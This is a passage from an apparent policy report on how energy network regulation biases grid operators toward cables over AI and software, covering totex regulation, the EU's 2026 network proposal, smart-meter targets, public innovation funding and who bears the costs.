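Early tests of the theory on American power plants gave mixed results. Courville and Spann each found signs of excess capital in 1974, while Boyes found none in 1976. Later evidence is stronger. *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (Cicala, 2015) compared coal plants in states that ended this kind of regulation with similar plants elsewhere, and found that the deregulated plants chose less capital-intensive ways to cut sulphur emissions. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Werner and Jarvis) estimated that raising a utility's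 allowed return on equity by 1 percentage point increases its new capital investment by about 5%. These studies support the general argument, but they did not compare investment in cables with investment in software.

A company may prefer cables to software even when the allowed return is right. Brunekreeft and Rammerstorfer (2021), in *OPEX-risk as a source of CAPEX-bias in monopoly regulation*, point out that operating expenditure can also overrun, yet the company earns nothing for bearing that risk. Control-room software is new to many engineers, so the risk of overruns is probably higher than for a transformer, which they have installed hundreds of times.

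### Regulating total expenditure

Regulators can reduce the bias by treating capital and operating expenditure alike. Under total-expenditure ("totex") regulation, the regulator sets one budget for both. It adds a fixed share of the company's total spending to the company's asset base and lets the company keep part of any saving.

Suppose the regulator budgets EUR 10 million for the overloaded district, adds 70% of actual spending to the asset base and lets the company keep half of any saving. The reinforcement now adds EUR 7 million to the asset base and earns 70% of the earlier profit, or EUR 2.8 million. The software adds EUR 2.1 million, which earns EUR 0.84 million. The company also keeps EUR 3.5 million of the EUR 7 million it saved, which brings its total from the software to about EUR 4.3 million.

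| Rule | Choice | Company's extra profit | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate treatment | Reinforcement | EUR 4.0 million | EUR 14.0 million |
| Separate treatment | Software | EUR 0 | EUR 3.0 million |
| Total expenditure | Reinforcement | EUR 2.8 million | EUR 12.8 million |
| Total expenditure | Software | EUR 4.3 million | EUR 7.3 million |

The last column shows the cost plus the company's extra profit, excluding the ordinary cost of capital. Customers pay more for software under the new rule than if the company passed it on at cost, but under the old rule the company had no reason to choose software.

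Treating both kinds of spending alike would still favour the reinforcement unless the company kept a share of the savings. The company would earn EUR 2.8 million from the reinforcement and only EUR 0.84 million from the software, because more spending would still mean more assets. To close that gap, it would have to keep at least 28% of the EUR 7 million saved. Network companies have kept between about a third and a half of savings under Britain's recent price controls. At one third, the software would earn the company about EUR 3.2 million, slightly more than the reinforcement.

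The method also depends on the regulator setting a good budget. If the company persuades the regulator that the district needs EUR 14 million, it can build the EUR 10 million reinforcement, claim a saving of EUR 4 million and keep half. A regulator who already knows about the software might budget only EUR 3 million, which would protect customers but remove the reward for finding cheaper solutions.

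### Whether it has changed companies' choices

Britain has the longest experience of regulating capital and operating spending together. Ofgem began to equalise their treatment for electricity distribution in 2010, then applied total-expenditure regulation to transmission in 2013 and to electricity distribution in 2015. Distribution companies later began paying customers and battery owners to shift demand, an operating cost that can replace grid reinforcement. By 2022 they had contracted nearly 2 GW of this flexibility, up from almost none in 2017.

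The timing suggests that the new rules allowed this change but did not cause it alone. Growth came several years after the reform, when the government and Ofgem were also pressing companies to consider flexibility before building new infrastructure. All British distribution companies moved to the new rules at the same time, so there is no comparison group. Flexibility contracts are also only indirect evidence about AI.

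Under the reform, customers overpaid where budgets were too generous. Citizens Advice estimated in 2017 that network companies would make £7.5 billion in unjustified profit over eight years of price controls, partly because Ofgem had overestimated their costs and risks. The companies disputed this. Their accounts don't show whether a company underspent because it found a cheaper method or because it had asked for too much.

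Other countries have used different versions. Australia sets separate budgets for capital and operating spending but lets companies keep about 30% of savings on either, and it pays a bonus for projects that manage demand. Italy introduced total-expenditure regulation for its electricity networks in 2024, too recently to judge the results. Germany compares operators' total costs, but since 2019 its rules have let distribution operators raise their income each year to cover the capital costs of new investment. Most operating costs stay tied to an earlier base year, so an operator that subscribes to new software between base years can wait years to recover the cost. The regulator is replacing these rules.

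A better test would compare companies whose rules changed at different times. Italy and Germany could provide one if their regulators published how often each operator chose software or flexibility over a new line, before and after its rules changed.

### Cloud software in the United States

American utilities that bought software and ran it on their own computers could usually add the cost to their assets and earn a return on it. If they rented the same software over the internet, the fee counted as an operating cost. This rule favoured older systems, although many AI products are available only as cloud services.

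In 2016 the national association of state utility regulators urged its members to consider treating cloud-based and on-premises software alike. The same year, New York's regulator decided that utilities could earn a return on prepaid software contracts. American accounting standards have allowed companies to record the set-up costs of cloud services as assets since 2018, and FERC told utilities in 2019 how to do this in their regulatory accounts. Ordinary subscription fees remain operating costs unless a state decides otherwise.

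These changes matter less for the choice between software and cables. If a utility prepays USD 3 million for five years of cloud software and earns 2 percentage points above its cost of capital, its average unrecovered balance is USD 1.5 million and its extra profit over the five years is about USD 150,000. A USD 10 million power line would earn about USD 4 million in extra profit, because it costs more and stays in the asset base eight times as long. The rules remove a reason to avoid the cloud but leave most of the bias towards physical assets. Their effect on utilities' choices is hard to measure, since companies in every industry moved to the cloud in the same years.

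### What the EU proposal would change

The European Commission's July 2026 proposal, which also contains the data-sharing rules discussed earlier, addresses the bias through a revised Article 18. Network charges would reflect only the costs, both capital and operating, of an "efficient and structurally comparable" operator. Regulators would have to set common performance indicators and give operators incentives to use flexibility, digital tools and other alternatives to new lines.

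The article does not specify what share of spending should be added to the asset base or how much of a saving the company may keep. A regulator could therefore claim to comply while leaving cables more profitable than software. The Commission could later adopt binding guidelines on how regulators calculate charges, but those might not address these questions either.

The transparency rules may do more, because regulators would have to publish, or make operators publish, the operators' capital expenditure, returns, depreciation and operating expenditure. Researchers could then compare operators' spending with the returns their regulators allow, which they need to do to test Averch and Johnson's theory.

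Article 18a would require regulators to promote smart and digital solutions, and prioritise them in network plans, wherever they efficiently improve the grid's capacity, flexibility or reliability. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, would recommend a set of smart-grid indicators. If the law took effect in mid-June 2027, the main deadlines would be as follows.

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
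| 1 July 2028 | Regulators start publishing network costs; ACER recommends indicators |
| 1 July 2029 | ACER compares transmission operators' efficiency |
| 1 July 2030 | National regulators compare distribution operators' efficiency |
| Mid-2031 | ACER's first report on the uptake of smart-grid technology, if the recommendation is on time |

The proposal foresees only two extra staff at ACER for all its new tasks.

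In January 2026, ACER (2026) published indicators that measure the performance of technology for getting more out of transmission lines, and CEER (2026) proposed a limited set for distribution networks. Agence Europe's *ACER introduces three new indicators to measure effectiveness of grid-enhancing technologies* reports that few countries systematically measure how well such technology works. Without baseline measurements, it will be hard to show that the new rules improved anything.

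Both sets of indicators sensibly measure outputs. An operator that puts sensors on ten lines but uses the readings from only two would score well on a count of sensors but poorly on extra capacity. Operators can still influence output figures, however. If a line's fixed limit was too cautious, the gain from dynamic line rating will look larger than it is, so regulators should check that limit. Indicators also change behaviour only if the results have consequences for operators. The proposal requires regulators to set indicators but lets them decide how much income an operator gains or loses based on the results.

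### How regulators and consumer groups responded

The regulators mainly object to the Commission's role. CEER's *Network Tariff Design is the Regulators' Job* (2026), published on the day of the proposal, warned that the proposed text could undermine regulators' independence and said that EU law need only set core principles. In September, CEER again asked for common principles instead of detailed rules, because networks and consumption differ between countries.

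The regulators are defending their own powers, but their argument has some merit. Independence stops governments from holding charges down before an election and leaving the grid short of money. But national regulators have had decades to remove the preference for cables, and many haven't. A reasonable compromise would be for EU law to require comparable rewards for software and cables that achieve the same result, while letting each regulator choose the method.

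In its response to the leaked draft, Germany's BDEW wanted the Commission to drop the European smart-grid indicators and cut the publication and comparison duties to a minimum. It argued that European comparisons miss differences in networks, population density and demand. Good comparisons can adjust for some of these differences. BDEW's objection to publication is less persuasive than its warning about crude rankings, because its members include the companies whose costs would become easier to compare.

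The EESC called for more emphasis on incentives that improve operators' performance. Its rapporteur, Christophe Béguinet, focused on bills, saying that consumers "need to know exactly what they are paying for and why" (The Brussels Times, *EU advisory body calls for transparency in rising electricity grid costs*, 2026).

The European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the wider package of measures published that day. Its statement, *Consumers stand to enjoy more affordable electricity bills under EU plans* (2026), covers taxes, heat pumps and electric cars but does not mention smart meters or how network companies earn their income. The omission is understandable, since a tax cut appears on the next bill, while capital bias adds to bills for 40 years without being listed separately. But it leaves regulators and the industry to argue over the rules with little pressure from consumers.

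### The smart-meter mandate

Article 18b sets the smart-meter targets at 50% of customers by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2033. Countries that start below 30% get one extra year to meet each target. Member states can currently limit their rollout if a national study finds that the costs exceed the benefits. Under the proposal, they could do so only for meters beyond the 75% level.

E&E News' *Document* reports that a leaked draft set the second target at 65%. Energy Cities (2026), a network of local governments, supported binding targets and wanted higher ones for countries that were already well advanced. The final text raised the second target to 75% but kept it the same for every country, so it requires nothing new of the fifteen already above 80%.

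The draft's 65% target for smart meters would require Germany to change its approach. German law starts with the customers who matter most to the grid, such as owners of solar panels and homes that use more than 6,000 kWh a year. Germany has about 56.5 million metering points, and according to BDEW only about 4.7 million of them must be fitted with smart meters. BDEW calculated that the target would require 37 million smart meters, or 5.3 million a year, and said that installers could not manage this.

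A 75% target would mean about 42 million meters, but Germany would almost certainly qualify for the extra year. Installing them over 2027–2034 would again require 5.3 million a year. This probably overstates the task, because it ignores meters already installed and the law counts customers, some of whom have more than one metering point.

The argument for giving smart meters to large users first is that they gain most. The European Commission has put the average cost of a smart meter in the EU at EUR 180–200. A small household that uses 1,500 kWh a year at 30 cents per kWh and saves 2% with the meter would save EUR 9 a year. It would need about 21 years to recover EUR 190, which is longer than many meters last. A household that moves 2,500 kWh of car charging a year to hours that are 10 cents per kWh cheaper would save EUR 250 a year and recover the cost in about nine months.

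The case for a wider rollout of smart meters is that some benefits depend on many households having them. A distribution operator can locate faults and overloaded cables more easily if most homes on a street have smart meters. Suppliers are also more likely to offer variable prices when many customers can use them. The Commission points to Slovenia, where peak load fell by more than 2.4% after new network charges in 2024, although weather and other changes may have contributed.

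For AI, the order in which homes get meters may matter more than how many eventually get them. A model trained only on homes with high consumption would overestimate demand in other homes. But forecasting doesn't need readings from 75% of homes. If Germany gave smart meters to tens of thousands of randomly chosen smaller households, developers could correct much of the bias at a small fraction of the cost. The main justification for the mandate therefore has to be variable prices and better grid operation.

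A target based on installations can also include meters that don't work properly. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2023 that about 3 million smart meters, or 9%, were not working properly. Many were running in "traditional mode", in which the customer has to read the meter. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion smart metering policy framework design post 2025* describes government plans to finish the household rollout by 2030 and repair such meters urgently. The EU could avoid this problem by counting only meters that have delivered readings in the past month.

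The proposal provides no new money for the meters and encourages governments to use existing EU funds, so customers in most countries will probably pay for them through their bills.

### What public funding has achieved

Public money for AI in energy comes from taxes or from a levy on network customers. Tax-funded programmes include Horizon Europe, whose calls of about EUR 75 million for 2026–2027 support projects such as data pooling. That is less than 0.5% of the digital investment the Commission expected in EU grids each year, so the calls can pay for research and prototypes but not for wide adoption.

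The largest American programme was the Smart Grid Investment Grant, part of the 2009 economic stimulus. The federal government contributed USD 3.4 billion and utilities added about USD 4.5 billion. Its 99 projects installed more than 15 million smart meters and thousands of automated switches. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, the switches helped the local utility restore power up to 17 hours sooner after a storm in July 2012.

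American utilities made much less use of the data. In *Leveraging Advanced Metering Infrastructure to Save Energy* (2020), Gold, Waters and York checked 52 large utilities for six ways of using smart meters to save energy and found only one that used all six. The grants had paid for equipment, while utilities still earned more by selling electricity and building assets than by helping customers use less.

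Grant funding carries political risk. The 2021 US infrastructure law provided USD 10.5 billion for a grid resilience and innovation programme, including USD 3 billion for smart-grid projects. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced that it was cancelling energy awards worth about USD 7.6 billion, some of them from this programme. Utilities that had hired staff or signed contracts relying on a cancelled grant then had to find other funding or stop the work.

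Britain pays for much of its network innovation through an allowance in customers' bills. Its Low Carbon Networks Fund offered distribution companies up to £500 million between 2010 and 2015. Consultants who evaluated the fund for Ofgem in 2016 estimated net benefits of £1.1–1.7 billion, or 4.5–6.5 times the cost. Most of these benefits were forecasts that depended on companies adopting the tested methods later.

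Its successor, the Strategic Innovation Fund, set aside £450 million for 2021–2026 and pays in stages. A project first receives up to about £150,000 to study an idea, and only the better ones get money for a prototype and then a full trial. Suppose one idea in ten works and a full trial costs £3 million. Running full trials of all ten would cost £30 million. If ten studies at £150,000 each first ruled out seven of the nine bad ideas, the studies would cost £1.5 million and the three remaining trials £9 million, for a total of £10.5 million.

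Neither kind of funding corrects the incentive to build. If a grant paid for the EUR 3 million software in the earlier example, the company would still earn nothing from the software but EUR 4 million from the reinforcement. Grants are most useful for work that benefits many companies, such as shared datasets, and for small operators that can't afford a first project. Changing how a large operator earns its income is likely to achieve more than giving it a grant, because it already has the money.

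### Who pays and who benefits

The European Commission estimates that network charges make up 24–29% of an average household's electricity bill, and that total grid costs could rise by up to 60% between 2022 and 2050. For a household that pays EUR 1,000 a year for electricity, a 60% rise would add about EUR 145–175 if consumption across the network stayed the same. The increase per household would be smaller if charges on the electricity used by new electric cars and heat pumps covered part of the cost.

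Software that delays the need for new power lines can limit the rise in network charges for everyone, but the direct savings go mainly to people who can shift their electricity use to cheaper hours. A tenant with a refrigerator and a few lamps helps pay for the meters and data systems but gains little from cheap power at 3:00. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Fair allocation of energy network costs* (2025) suggests first encouraging flexible consumption, to reduce the investment needed, and then dividing the remaining cost in a way that protects the most vulnerable customers.

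Governments could also pay part of the cost from taxes, which usually depend more on income than network charges do. The proposal would allow this only temporarily, and only for the extra costs of speeding up decarbonisation, industrial electrification or market integration. Digitalisation is not listed, so a government that wanted to fund a data platform this way would have to show that the platform served one of those aims.

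Customers also carry much of the risk of failure, and companies in S&P Global's survey had already ended about a third of their recent AI projects. If the software in the earlier example doesn't work and the operator has to build the reinforcement anyway, the total cost is EUR 13 million, EUR 3 million over budget. Under total-expenditure regulation, the operator pays half of the overrun, but it also earns a return on the capitalised part of the wasted money. It ends up about EUR 0.7 million worse off than if it had built the reinforcement at once, while customers lose about EUR 2.3 million, almost four-fifths of the total loss despite the nominally equal split.

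Even so, the rule gives the company a sensible reason to take risks. With these figures, it gains on average from trying the software whenever the chance of success is above 30%, which is also when trying it lowers the expected total cost. If customers repaid the software at cost and the reinforcement earned its full return, the company would never gain from trying.

Regulators can shift more of the loss to shareholders by refusing to let a company recover money it spent carelessly. Xcel Energy's SmartGridCity, an early smart-grid project in Boulder, Colorado, was expected to cost the company about USD 15 million but cost almost USD 45 million. The state's regulator refused to let Xcel charge customers for USD 16.6 million, so customers paid a little over 60% of the final cost. If regulators did this after every failure, companies would learn to avoid anything new. It is fairer to judge whether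 the decision was reasonable when the company made it and whether managers stopped once the results were poor.

Publishing the results of failed projects costs little and can prevent some of these losses. British network companies must report what they learned from projects funded through the innovation allowances, including failed ones, so that one company's customers are less likely to pay for a mistake another company has already made.
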